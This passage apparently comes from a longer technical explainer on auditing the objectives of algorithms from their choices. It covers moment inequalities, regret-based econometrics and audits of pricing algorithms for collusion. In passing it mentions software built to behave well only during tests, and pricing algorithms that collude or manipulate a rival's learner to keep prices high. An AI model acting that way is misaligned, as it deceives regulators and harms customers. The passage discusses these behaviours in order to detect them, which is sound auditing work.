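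A selection rule would have mattered a great deal in this industry. In the same version of the model, about 95% of markets had equilibria with different sets of airlines, and in 52% even the number of airlines could differ. The assumption that all airlines affect each other equally also mattered. The estimated effect of distance on profits was between 4.4 and 7.0 with that assumption and between 0.1 and 1.0 without it. The model is still a rough description of the industry, since the airlines that actually served a market matched one of its predicted equilibria only about a third of the time.

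Ciliberto and Tamer also predicted the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that limited most flights from the Dallas Love Field airport to nearby states. They predicted that the share of the airport's 93 markets without any service would fall by 62% to 65%. This prediction doesn't depend on a selection rule, because "no service" is the only equilibrium when no airline could profit from serving a market alone.

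For individual airlines, they could report only how large the change might be. For small low-cost carriers, the figure was 36% to 42% if the unknown parts of different airlines' profits could be correlated, and 84% to 87% if they were independent. These narrow ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. Even with the selection rule left open, the results still depended on the model's other assumptions.

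After Congress partly lifted the restrictions in 2006, Southwest began offering one-stop and connecting service from Love Field to 43 cities outside the old area. This matches the direction of the prediction, but Ciliberto and Tamer were concerned that their method might overstate the effect. Their model also takes each airline's wider network as fixed, so they present the results as short-run predictions.

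An auditor studying prices faces a further problem, because a firm charges prices only in the markets it has chosen to enter. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2021) modelled entry and pricing together in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* and found that ignoring airlines' choice of markets biases estimates of how strongly demand responds to price.

### Inverse game theory

Computer scientists use the term inverse game theory for recovering players' payoffs from their behaviour. Many who work on this avoid the selection problem by assuming a type of equilibrium that yields only one prediction. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does so for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper consists of theory and numerical experiments.

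They assume a quantal response equilibrium. Each player makes softmax choices, as in the single-agent case, based on how well each action does on average against the other player's actual behaviour. If μ(a) is the probability that a player chooses action a, and Q(a) is the average payoff of that action, then

Q(a) − Q(1) = (1/η) × log(μ(a)/μ(1)),

where action 1 serves as the point of comparison and η is the players' precision, which the analyst has to know. The noise in the players' choices again makes the size of payoff differences visible, and in a zero-sum game it also leaves exactly one equilibrium. The analyst therefore gets equations instead of inequalities.

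The observed frequencies usually supply too few equations to determine the payoffs. If each player has three actions, the game has nine payoffs but only four equations. Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the weights have a unique solution exactly when the number of independent equations equals the number of weights.

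Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and player 1 wins s dollars from player 2 if the choices match and loses s dollars if they don't. In equilibrium each player chooses left half the time, whatever s is. There are two equations for one unknown, but both reduce to 0 = 0, so the players' behaviour is consistent with any value of s, including zero. When the solution isn't unique, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit, which researchers call the feasible set. They extend the method to games that move through a series of states.

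Liao and colleagues suggest auditing pricing algorithms as an application and mention the concern that such algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The zero-sum assumption fits this use poorly because two sellers can both profit from high prices at their customers' expense, whereas in a zero-sum game no outcome is better for both players. An auditor who used the zero-sum version would therefore rule out a shared gain before looking at the data.

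Without the zero-sum assumption, an auditor can treat each player as a single agent whose environment includes the other player. A pair of reward functions is feasible if neither player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. This requirement is so weak that a reward of zero for everything always meets it, because no change in behaviour would then increase a player's reward.

The booking assistant's possible rewards could predict different behaviour once travellers responded differently to its messages. For a pricing agent, a change in the rival's behaviour can have the same effect. The auditor could perfectly describe how the agent competes with its present rival and still mispredict what the agent would do after a merger.

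Liao and colleagues describe a 2013 method by Kevin Waugh and colleagues for predicting behaviour without settling on one set of payoffs. It assumes a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal as long as none of them gains by ignoring it. Many patterns of behaviour can satisfy this condition, and the method picks the most random one. That may be sensible for prediction, but an auditor who used this selection rule would need a reason to believe it holds.

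The predictions in the entry game also depend heavily on assuming equilibrium. A weaker assumption is that each agent enters whenever its gain exceeds its loss from competition, and that each expects the other to do the same. Andres Aradillas-Lopez and Elie Tamer studied assumptions of this kind in 2008, as Molinari notes. The outcomes in the first three rows of the table of cases stay the same, but in contested markets each agent may guess wrongly about the other, so both might enter or both might stay out.

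The lower limits on d₁ and d₂ remain 0.35 and 0.40, because an agent still leaves a market to its rival only when its gain is below its loss from competition. The upper limits rise from 0.583 and 0.615 to 1. Without assuming equilibrium, the auditor can therefore show that each agent loses from the other's entry, but can't set a useful upper limit on the loss. AI agents that are still learning about each other may often guess wrongly, so an auditor who wants to rely on the upper limits of 0.583 and 0.615 needs evidence that the agents' behaviour has settled.

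## Turning observed choices into limits on an objective

In the entry game, the auditor had to assume how the agents' gains varied across markets. An auditor who can estimate what each option was worth does not need that assumption. The auditor instead assumes that, given the information the system had when it chose, the option it picked was on average worth at least as much to it as any feasible alternative. Economists call this revealed preference, and *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization* (Kline, Pakes and Tamer, 2021) traces it to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumer choice.

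In *Moment Inequalities and Their Application* (a 2011 working paper that became a 2015 article in *Econometrica*), Pakes, Porter and colleagues show that an analyst can use the premise without knowing what information each agent had or the shape of the error distribution. The analyst also does not need a selection rule when a market has several equilibria, because the premise holds in all of them. However, the analyst must estimate what the rejected option would have earned, which can be hard because other prices might have changed if the agent had chosen differently.

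### Two choices by a recommender

Suppose a recommender maximises

revenue + w × user benefit.

Revenue has a weight of 1, so w is the amount of revenue the recommender would give up for one more unit of user benefit. It shows a user an item with revenue 5 and benefit 2 when it could have shown one with revenue 3 and benefit 6. By the premise,

5 + 2w ≥ 3 + 6w, so w ≤ 0.5.

Another time it shows an item with revenue 2 and benefit 7 instead of one with revenue 3 and benefit 2. Then

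2 + 7w ≥ 3 + 2w, so w ≥ 0.2.

The identified set for w runs from 0.2 to 0.5. The upper limit comes from a case where the recommender passed up 4 units of benefit to gain 2 of revenue, and the lower limit from a case where it gave up 1 of revenue to gain 5 of benefit. If the recommender had picked an item that was better on both counts, the auditor would have learned nothing about w, because that item scores higher at any positive w.

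User benefit is hard to measure. If each difference in benefit may be off by 1 unit in either direction, the 4 units the recommender passed up could be 3, which raises the upper limit to 2/3. The 5 units it gained could be 6, which reduces the lower limit to 1/6. The range therefore widens to about 0.17 to 0.67.

The auditor can also relax the assumption that the recommender always picks the best option by allowing for choices that are close to the best, as Pakes and colleagues suggest. If a rejected item could have been worth up to 10% more than the chosen one, and the benefits are exact, the range is 0.14 to 0.66.

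### Averaging over many choices

An auditor who knows only the largest possible error has to allow for the worst case. But if the errors average out to zero, the auditor can average the choices first. Suppose there are 400 choices like each of the two above, and the auditor overstates the benefit difference by 1 in half of them and understates it by 1 in the rest. The average differences are then 4 and 5, and the range is again 0.2 to 0.5. A moment inequality is a condition on an average like this one:

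average of (revenue gain + w × benefit gain) ≥ 0,

where each gain is the chosen item's value minus the alternative's.

The auditor has to average across choices before working out the limits. Taking a limit from each choice and keeping the tightest ones would give 0.25 to 0.4, which is narrower than the correct range. If the errors were 2 in either direction, both limits would be exactly one third, so bad data would produce a single precise answer. With larger errors, the lower limit would exceed the upper one and no value of w would satisfy both.

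Averaging all 800 choices together doesn't work either. The revenue gains of 2 and −1 average 0.5, and so do the benefit gains of −4 and 5. The condition becomes 0.5 + 0.5w ≥ 0, which holds for every positive w. The auditor therefore needs separate averages for different groups of choices.

Grouping choices by the auditor's own measure of benefit would bring the errors back, because the items with the highest measured benefit tend to be those whose benefit the auditor overestimated. It is safer to group choices by what economists call an instrument, a variable that the system knew when it chose and that is unrelated to the auditor's errors. For a recommender, the instrument might be whether a seller was paying a higher commission that week. The auditor can use it to select a group of choices or, more generally, to weight some choices more than others, as long as no weight is negative.

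### What the system knew and the auditor didn't

Averaging removes only errors that are unrelated to the choice, such as mistakes in the system's forecasts or the auditor's measurements. Pakes and colleagues warn that factors the agent knew about but the analyst can't see may average to zero over all options but not over the chosen ones, because the agent chose partly on the basis of those factors.

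Suppose a recommender's true w is 0.8, and it repeatedly chooses between item A, with revenue 5 and benefit 2, and item B, with revenue 3 and benefit 6. A is worth 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6, and B is worth 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. But a sponsor secretly pays 2 extra for showing A half the time and 2 extra for showing B the other half, so the recommender shows each item half the time.

An auditor who doesn't know about the sponsor concludes from the choices of A that w is at most 0.5, and from the choices of B that it is at least 0.5, so w appears to be exactly 0.5. This is wrong, and unlimited data would give the same result. If the auditor allowed for a hidden payment of up to 2 either way, the range would be 0 to 1, which is much wider but contains the true value.

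Sometimes the analyst can find a comparison in which the hidden factor averages out. Pakes and colleagues consider firms that decide how many machines to install. Each machine costs a firm θ, the average across firms, plus an amount that only the firm knows. Whatever number a firm chose, it must have expected one more machine to bring in no more than that machine would cost. The private amounts cancel across all firms, so the average extra revenue from one more machine is a lower limit on θ. An auditor could treat the number of advertisements on a page in the same way.

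The upper limit comes from what each firm would have lost by installing one machine fewer, but a firm with no machines could not have installed fewer. Leaving those firms out would bring back the selection problem, since they probably installed none because their costs were high. Pakes and colleagues address this by assuming that private costs are spread symmetrically around the average, so the costs of the lowest-cost firms can be used to infer how high the highest costs might be.

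### Price, distance and quality in California births

Another solution is to pair up opposite choices. In *Hospital Choices, Hospital Prices, and Financial Incentives to Physicians*, Ho and Pakes (2014) used this approach to estimate how much hospital prices affected where privately insured women in California gave birth in 2003. These were human decisions, in which patients, doctors and insurers all had some influence. Ho and Pakes estimated the weights that would account for the resulting choices without modeling how the three groups reached them.

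Many insurers in California paid groups of doctors by capitation, a fixed monthly payment per patient. These groups usually shared in any savings on hospital bills, and some had to pay the bills themselves, so they had a reason to prefer cheaper hospitals. The capitated share of payments to primary doctors ranged from 38% at Blue Cross to 97% at Pacificare. Ho and Pakes asked whether price had more influence on hospital choice where capitation was more common.

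In their model, the value of a hospital is

quality − distance − c × price,

where c is the number of extra miles that a saving of $1,000 is worth. Quality can differ by insurer and by how ill the patient is. The difficulty is that good hospitals may charge more and matter most to the sickest patients, so an analyst who can't measure quality might conclude that high prices attract people.

Ho and Pakes therefore matched patients who had the same insurer and the same severity of illness but went to different hospitals, though each could have gone to the other's hospital. Suppose one woman chose hospital A, which was $3,000 cheaper for her than hospital B but 10 miles further away. The other chose B, which was $1,000 more expensive for her than A but 2 miles nearer. Compared with swapping hospitals, they saved $2,000 in total and travelled 8 extra miles. The hospitals' quality cancels out because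 one woman chose A over B and the other chose B over A. So $1,000 was worth at least 4 miles. Pairs who together paid more and travelled less give upper limits on how many miles $1,000 was worth.

The method works only if the price gap between two hospitals differs among women whose illness is equally severe. To get this variation, Ho and Pakes used the number of secondary conditions at the patient's highest level of seriousness. Obstetricians told them that a second such condition would add tests and drugs to the bill but was unlikely to change the choice of hospital. If it did change the choice, quality would no longer cancel. As a check, Ho and Pakes compared health outcomes between women in the same severity group with different expected prices and found no significant differences.

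They also had no record of what insurers paid, so they multiplied list prices by each hospital's average discount and relied on averaging to remove the errors. The analysis covered 64,691 patients and 157 hospitals. The table shows their main estimates converted into miles, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For two insurers, they repeated the analysis without the few inequalities that the data violated most clearly.

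| Insurer | Capitated share | Miles worth $1,000 | Without the worst violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacificare | 97% | 15.0 (13.4 to 16.8) | – |
| Aetna | 91% | 9.2 (8.6 to 9.5) | – |
| Health Net | 80% | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.7) | 7.8 (4.4 to 8.0) |
| Cigna | 75% | 3.5 (3.3 to 4.0) | – |
| Blue Shield | 57% | 0.6 (−2.3 to 1.5) | – |
| Blue Cross | 38% | 1.0 (0.1 to 2.4) | 2.9 (2.5 to 3.1) |

Price mattered at every insurer except possibly Blue Shield, the only non-profit, which Ho and Pakes left out of their later analysis. It mattered most at the two insurers with the most capitation. The rest of the ranking is less certain. Health Net ranks above Cigna, as its capitation rate would suggest, only after Ho and Pakes drop 2 of Health Net's 182 inequalities. With some other measures of price or distance, dropping those two puts Health Net above even Pacificare.

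The small number of insurers also makes it hard to show that capitation was the cause. Ho and Pakes acknowledge that cost-conscious doctors may have joined the groups that insurers paid by capitation.

Ho and Pakes compared these results with a logit, economists' name for the softmax model. Over all patients, the logit estimate implied that higher prices attracted patients. Even for Pacificare's healthiest patients, for whom price mattered most, the logit equated $1,000 with only about 0.4 miles, compared with 15 miles for all Pacificare patients under the inequalities. The logit treated the constructed prices as exact, which tends to understate their effect, and it could adjust only roughly for differences in quality by severity. When they limited the logit to the healthiest half of patients, the estimated effect of price changed from positive to negative, which suggests that quality was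 at least part of the problem.

Finally, they used the price weights to estimate differences in quality between hospitals. Insurers' rankings of hospitals were similar enough to put on one scale. On that scale, the trade-off between price and quality was almost identical at the five remaining insurers, but the trade-off between price and distance differed. Insurers with more capitation sent patients further to save money but didn't accept lower quality. None of 40 comparisons of health outcomes between insurers showed a significant difference. However, "quality" here means anything besides price and distance that attracts referrals, and the price-quality trade-off varied much more in the smaller markets and patient groups.

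### From hospitals to recommenders

An auditor could also use matching on a recommender. If the system shows two similar users different items, and could have shown each user the other's item, adding the inequalities implied by the two choices cancels anything about the items that counts equally for both users. The auditor can even create test accounts with identical histories, whereas Ho and Pakes had to rely on recorded diagnoses. With access to the operator's logs, the auditor might also see the revenue and engagement that the system predicted when it made each choice.

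Hidden factors are likely to be a bigger problem. Ho and Pakes could ask obstetricians what a doctor takes into account. A recommender may combine thousands of signals about a particular user and item, and a signal specific to one combination doesn't cancel in a matched pair. The auditor may not know the alternatives either. Ho and Pakes could work out each insurer's hospital network from its patients' records, but recommenders often discard most items before the final ranking, so an auditor might infer a limit on w from an item that was never available.

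Hospital prices are in dollars and distances in miles, but user benefit has no agreed unit, so any limit on w depends on how the auditor measures benefit. A recommender also sometimes shows items at random to learn how users react. Those choices carry no information about w, and if the auditor can't identify them, some of the inequalities will probably fail.

### From a sample to a confidence set

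With a finite sample, the auditor has to allow for sampling error, usually by testing each candidate value of w separately. For each candidate, the auditor calculates the averages that should not be negative and rejects the candidate if any average is further below zero than sampling error could plausibly explain. The remaining values form the confidence set.

Suppose the average gain in each of the two groups of 400 choices has a standard error of 0.2. If w were 0.6, the average gain in the group that gives the upper limit would be 2 − 4 × 0.6 = −0.4, two standard errors below zero. For two inequalities and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the true value, the threshold is about 1.96 standard errors, so the auditor rejects 0.6. At 0.55 the average is only one standard error below zero, so the auditor does not reject it. Testing every value this way gives a confidence set from 0.12 to 0.60,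 compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for unlimited data.

The auditor can narrow the set slightly by identifying which inequalities chance could plausibly violate. At w = 0.6, the average for the other group is 2, which is ten standard errors above zero, so chance is very unlikely to make it negative. Economists call such an inequality slack. They call an inequality binding when its true average is exactly zero. If the auditor sets the threshold using only the inequalities that might be binding, the threshold falls to about 1.65 and the set shrinks to 0.13 to 0.58. *A User's Guide for Inference in Models Defined by Moment Inequalities* (Canay, Illanes and Velez, 2023) recommends a method that uses the data to set aside the slack inequalities and allows for a small chance of misjudging one.

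That narrower set contains the true w in 95% of samples. Covering the whole identified set with the same probability requires a wider interval, roughly the original 0.12 to 0.60, because the interval could miss at either end. Canay and colleagues focus on covering the true value, which most researchers care about more. An auditor who promises not to exclude any value in the identified set would need the wider interval.

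Adding inequalities can widen the bounds. With 100 inequalities that might all be binding, the threshold would be about 3.3 standard errors, and the set in the example would run from 0.07 to 0.66. Canay and colleagues saw this widening when they estimated Coca-Cola's monthly fixed cost of offering a drink in a US city. They assumed that the company offered a drink where it expected the extra profit to cover that cost. With 55 inequalities, the interval for the cost was −$3,200 to $27,000. Adding instruments that turned out to be weak raised the number of inequalities to 220 and widened the interval to −$11,500 to $31,100. A bootstrap, which estimates the threshold by repeatedly resampling the data, gave a narrower interval of $4,300 to $23,300 in both cases.

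Most of their other advice is about keeping the problem manageable. They tested 1,401 candidate values for each company's cost. A grid that fine for six unknowns would have more than 7 quintillion points. Optimisation software can search without a grid, but in one of their more complicated models Matlab, Python and R gave different answers. They therefore prefer a model with few unknowns and an explicit allowance for hidden factors. They also recommend reporting the smallest number of observations behind any inequality. They warn against searching for subgroups that happen to narrow the range, because the auditor's errors may not average to zero in those subgroups.

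### When the model is wrong

Misspecification means that an assumption behind the bounds is false. It can produce an empty set. Suppose the recommender with the secret sponsor also chooses between an item with revenue 6 and benefit 2 and one with revenue 3 and benefit 6, under the same hidden payments. It again shows each item half the time, so the auditor would infer that w is exactly 0.75. The first pair implied exactly 0.5. No value fits both pairs, so the auditor knows that something is wrong.

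An auditor with only the first pair gets no such warning. The audit looks unusually successful, but its answer is 0.5 and the true value is 0.8. Canay and colleagues call this spurious precision. As a model's errors grow, the range can shrink before it disappears, so an auditor should be suspicious of a very short range from rough data.

Ho and Pakes faced a mild version of this problem. In all but one of their main specifications, no price weight satisfied every inequality, so they reported the value that came closest. Chance alone can cause this, because with many inequalities the tightest limits in a sample tend to be too tight, as in the recommender example. At the reported values, the data violated 60 of the 977 inequalities, only 7 of them by more than two standard errors. A formal test of whether some value could satisfy all the inequalities didn't reject the model.

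The test result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the short intervals are right. Ho and Pakes note that hidden factors specific to a patient and a hospital would make their bounds too narrow, but they argue that such factors would also have produced more violations than they found. Still, Health Net's two intervals don't overlap, which suggests that neither includes all the uncertainty.

Canay and colleagues compared several remedies in their study of drinks. They looked at Coca-Cola and Energy Brands, a smaller company that Coca-Cola bought in 2007. The hidden factor was anything that made a drink unusually cheap or expensive to offer in a particular city. They tested only values between −$40,000 and $100,000, so an interval that reaches either end may extend further.

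| Treatment of hidden costs | Coca-Cola ($ thousands) | Energy Brands ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume there are none | 16.0 to 25.0 | −1.0 to 17.9 |
| Assume none, but re-centre the test | −11.3 to 48.9 | −1.0 to 17.9 |
| Assume none, but use a robust method | −40.0 to 100.0 | −2.8 to 58.0 |
| Allow an average of up to $500,000 | −3.2 to 27.0 | −40.0 to 41.9 |
| Allow an average of up to $1 million | −31.8 to 32.2 | −40.0 to 71.9 |

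The intervals in the top row are the shortest and probably the least trustworthy, since costs almost certainly differ between cities in ways the companies know about. Re-centring measures how much worse each candidate fits than the best one, so the set is never empty, but this doesn't correct spurious precision. The interval for Energy Brands didn't change, because some values already satisfied the inequalities.

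The robust method, which Andrews and Kwon proposed in 2019, loosens the inequalities by the smallest amount that lets some value satisfy them all. It then widens the interval further, because the data give only a rough estimate of that amount. For Coca-Cola, the method couldn't rule out any value. The interval may still miss the true cost, because the hidden factors may be larger than that smallest amount.

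In the last two rows, Canay and colleagues set an explicit cap on how far from zero hidden costs could average among the cities where a company offered a drink, or among those where it didn't. A cap of $500,000 leaves an interval only about $30,000 wide because hidden costs average zero over all cities. If a company offers a drink in 99% of them, an average hidden cost of $500,000 in the other 1% can shift the average in the 99% by only about $5,000. For a recommender, too, hidden factors can shift the average least for the choices it makes almost every time.

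The data can't determine the right cap, so Canay and colleagues advise researchers to state the cap they chose, defend it and show how the results change as it rises. If the confidence set is empty, they prefer that researchers report "NA" rather than the best-fitting value.

An auditor of software can test the method on a system whose objective is known, which Ho and Pakes couldn't do with doctors. The auditor can train a recommender with a known w, hide the signals that an outsider wouldn't see, and check whether the method's range contains that w. If it doesn't, the auditor shouldn't trust the method on a deployed system. If it does, the auditor still has to argue that the hidden signals in the deployed system are no stronger than those in the test.

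## Auditing learning algorithms through regret

A learning algorithm violates the revealed-preference premise by design, because some of its choices are experiments. An auditor can instead make the weaker assumption that, over a long period, the algorithm earned nearly as much as it would have by following some simple alternative rule. The average gain it missed is its learning regret.

Suppose a pricing algorithm earned $2.40 per visitor to an online shop over a month, and posting $5 all month would have earned $2.50. Its learning regret against the fixed $5 price is $0.10 per visitor. The comparison keeps the visitors and the rivals' prices as they were, so it ignores any reaction a different price might have caused.

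Low learning regret is a much easier standard to meet than equilibrium. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. But simple algorithms can push learning regret towards zero whatever the other players do. One such algorithm, exponential weights, chooses at random, favouring options that have earned more so far. With 20 options and payoffs of up to $1, its expected learning regret is at most 3.5 cents per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.35 cents after a million. An algorithm that sees only the payoff of the option it chose learns more slowly. For one well-known variant of this kind, the upper bound after a million rounds is about 2 cents per round.

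The algorithm's behaviour also doesn't have to settle, whereas the upper limits in the entry game required it to. In Hartline's example, two players of a version of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move. They cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever, yet neither would have gained by sticking to one move.

### Inferring what a click is worth

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used low learning regret to estimate v, the value of one click to an advertiser. A search engine auctions its advertising spaces each time someone searches. The advertiser's objective is the total value of its clicks minus its payments.

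For each alternative bid, the analyst works out what would have happened if the advertiser had made that bid in every auction while the other bids stayed the same. Let Δx be the resulting change in clicks per auction and Δp the change in payment. Switching would have changed the advertiser's average profit by vΔx − Δp. A value v and a learning regret of r therefore fit the data if

vΔx − Δp ≤ r for every alternative bid.

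The pairs of v and r that pass form what Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 0.10 more clicks per auction and cost $0.30 more, while a lower bid would have brought 0.20 fewer clicks and saved $0.40. Then

0.10v − 0.30 ≤ r, so v ≤ 3 + 10r,

−0.20v + 0.40 ≤ r, so v ≥ 2 − 5r.

If the advertiser did at least as well as it would have with either fixed bid, r is zero and a click is worth between $2 and $3. If it may have done up to $0.05 per auction worse than with the better fixed bid, the range widens to between $1.75 and $3.50.

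These are moment inequalities like those in the hospital study, with r as an allowance for poor choices. The data put no upper limit on r, so the analyst has to assume something about how well the algorithm learns. But the data can put a lower limit on r. Suppose another bid would have brought 0.10 more clicks for $0.15 more, so that v ≤ 1.5 + 10r. Then no value of v fits the data if r is zero. The smallest r that fits is about $0.033, at a click value of about $1.83. The analyst can conclude that some fixed bid would have beaten the advertiser's actual bids, whatever a click was worth to it.

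Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision surprisingly little. Under mild conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of auctions, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The error of an earlier method that assumed equilibrium shrinks at almost the same rate.

### Tests on Bing and in the laboratory

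Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertisers' accounts on Bing over one week. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because software probably managed them. The results therefore probably describe deployed algorithms, though the researchers didn't see the software.

For each advertisement, they reported the click value that implied the smallest learning regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. In a typical account, about 30% of the advertisements had learning regret close to zero or below it. Learning regret is negative when an advertiser changes its bid at the right moments and so earns more than any fixed bid would have. For the other 70%, relative regret was spread almost evenly between zero and 40%. The average bid was about 60% of the estimated value of a click.

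Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the advertisements with high learning regret were still in a learning phase. That is plausible, but the method assumes that a click's value stays the same all week, and a change in value could also produce high learning regret. They also couldn't check the estimates, because they didn't know what a click was worth to the advertisers.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could check their estimates of players' values because they had assigned those values themselves, at between 21 and 45 coins per click. The players were 120 people who competed in groups of five for 25 minutes, with an auction every second. They never settled on fixed bids, and they changed their bids more often as the game went on. Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value from the second half of the game, choosing the value that gave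 the smallest learning regret.

In auctions whose rules made it best to bid one's true value, this method had a typical error of 23.37%, compared with 23.38% for using the player's average bid as the estimate. Other groups played under the more complicated rules that search engines commonly use. There the method's typical error was 25.51%, compared with 28.94% and 30.60% for two methods that assume equilibrium, although only the difference from the 30.60% method was statistically significant. So the weaker assumption didn't make the estimates worse, even where the equilibrium prediction was simply that players bid their value.

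Results varied widely between players. Those with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value earned less than half of it. Low-value players kept bidding too much, perhaps out of frustration at always getting the worst positions. They behaved as if a click were worth more to them than it was, and every method overestimated their values. Under the search engines' rules, the estimate for the lowest-value players was on average 37% too high.

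Software may not share this bias. But a bidder with high learning regret at its true value may have low regret at another value, and the data don't show which value is the true one. Pricing audits have the same problem with sellers' costs.

### From bidders' values to sellers' prices

An analyst who assumes low learning regret can use the rationalizable set to bound a bidder's value. A regulator can instead assume bounds on the value and use the set to test whether learning regret was low. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed an audit of this kind for pricing algorithms, where the unknown in a seller's objective is its cost per unit, c. If the seller had low learning regret at some cost the regulator considers possible, its prices are consistent with competition. If its learning regret was high at every such cost, the seller repeatedly passed up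 profitable price changes, possibly because it was colluding with rivals to keep prices high.

A seller might also keep its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war. That could maximise its long-run profit, but the seller would still have high learning regret, because the comparison holds rivals' prices fixed. Hartline and colleagues want such a seller to fail the audit, since they regard high prices that depend on the threat of retaliation as collusive.

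"Competitive" here means only that each seller responds well to the market it faces, so sellers can pass the audit with prices far above cost. In the paper's main example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

The auditor works from a transcript, which records three things for each round:

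- the probability with which the algorithm chose each price
- the price it actually posted
- the quantity it sold at that price.

The transcript doesn't include the source code or the rivals' prices. Recording probabilities makes sense only if the algorithm randomises. A good algorithm has reason to randomise, since Hartline shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that its learning regret will vanish in every environment.

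The transcript comes from the algorithm's real operation, which Hartline and colleagues consider an important advantage over tests in simulated markets. A regulator can't test every input an algorithm might receive, and a company could design its software to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

### Why the best fixed price is too weak a benchmark

So far the alternative rule has been a single fixed bid or price. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which this benchmark fails to detect collusion. It has the same two sellers, but seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 charges the low-value buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

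Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer this way. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177 because it gives up the sales to low-value buyers. Seller 1 therefore has no learning regret when measured against a fixed price. But it would have earned an average of 0.019 more per buyer if it had competed for the other buyers by charging about 0.52 whenever it charged 0.66, while still charging low-value buyers 0.30.

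Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is a stricter form of learning regret that includes such missed gains. For each price the seller used, the auditor looks at the rounds in which it used that price and finds the best single replacement for those rounds. The gains are then added up:

calibrated regret = Σₚ max over q of (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) × [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)].

Here T is the number of rounds, πₜ(p) is the probability of posting price p in round t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would sell at that price. The replacement q can differ for each p.

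This lets sellers use private information. A hotel that charges more on weekdays because business travellers arrive then isn't colluding, even if its competitors do the same. But charging different prices shows that the seller can tell the situations apart, and each price has to be a good one for the rounds in which it appears. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can still avoid detection by never acting on information that would have led it to lower its price.

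There is a reason to prefer the stricter measure even when sellers have no private information. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Chang Wang and Chenhao Zhang prove that, in this case, one seller can lead another seller's algorithm to charge more than the equilibrium price. Both sellers earn more than in any equilibrium, and both have vanishing learning regret against the best fixed price.

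Hartline explains the weakness with a simpler game. Many common algorithms compare the total that each option would have earned since the start. A manipulator can behave one way for the first half of the game to build up a large total for one option, and then switch. The algorithm keeps choosing that option long after it has stopped giving good results. An algorithm with low calibrated regret has to do well in each option's rounds separately, so good results in the rounds where it chose one option can't make up for bad results in the rounds where it chose another.

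In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the first seller's algorithm can have vanishing calibrated regret while the second seller still keeps prices high. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the second seller would fail the audit, because it isn't responding as well as it could to the first. Prices can't stay above the equilibrium level if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. This answer works only if the regulator audits both sellers, since an audit of the first alone would find nothing wrong even though its customers were paying high prices.

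### Unknown costs and unseen demand

The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost or what it would have sold at other prices. Suppose a seller always charges $6, and demand is as follows:

| Price | Visitors who buy | Profit per visitor if cost is $0 | Profit per visitor if cost is $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| $6 | 40% | $2.40 | $1.60 |
| $7 | 30% | $2.10 | $1.50 |

At a cost of $0, the seller's learning regret is $0.10, because a price of $5 would have been better. At a cost of $0.50 the regret is $0.05, and at any cost from $1 to $3 it is zero. Hartline and colleagues give the seller the benefit of the doubt by using its plausible regret, the lowest learning regret at any cost the regulator considers possible. Plausible regret is $0.05 if the regulator knows that the cost is at most $0.50, but zero if the cost could be as high as $2.

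To fill in the middle column of the table, the auditor needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller didn't post. If the algorithm posts each price at least occasionally, the auditor can estimate this by giving more weight to sales at rarely posted prices. For example, when the algorithm posts a price that had a 10% probability of being chosen, the auditor multiplies the quantity sold by ten. In rounds when the algorithm posts a different price, the estimate for the 10% price is zero. If half the visitors would buy at the 10% price, the estimate averages 5 in the 10% of rounds when that price is posted and is 0 in the rest, so its overall average is 0.5, the correct value.

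This fails if there is a price the seller never posts. Suppose the seller sometimes posts $5 but never $7. The auditor assumes only that a higher price never increases sales, so anywhere from 0% to 40% of visitors might have bought at $7. If 40% had, the seller would have earned $2.00 per visitor instead of $1.60, at a cost of $2. The seller's learning regret at $6 could therefore be anything from zero to $0.40.

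No method can recover the exact figure, because it depends on whether 30% or 40% of visitors were willing to pay $7, and the transcript would be the same in both cases. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove more generally that if some demand is unseen, no audit can guarantee an estimate close to the true learning regret from both above and below. An audit can guarantee at most an upper limit on that regret.

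The pessimistic regret is the highest learning regret that fits the transcript. In the example it is $0.40 at any cost from $0 to $3, so the seller can't reduce it by claiming a higher cost within that range. The seller could easily clear itself by occasionally posting $7 and showing that fewer people buy at that price. The audit therefore assumes the most favourable possible cost for the seller but the least favourable possible demand. This is reasonable to the extent that the seller controls which prices it tries, but it is harsher on a seller with a good commercial reason to avoid a price.

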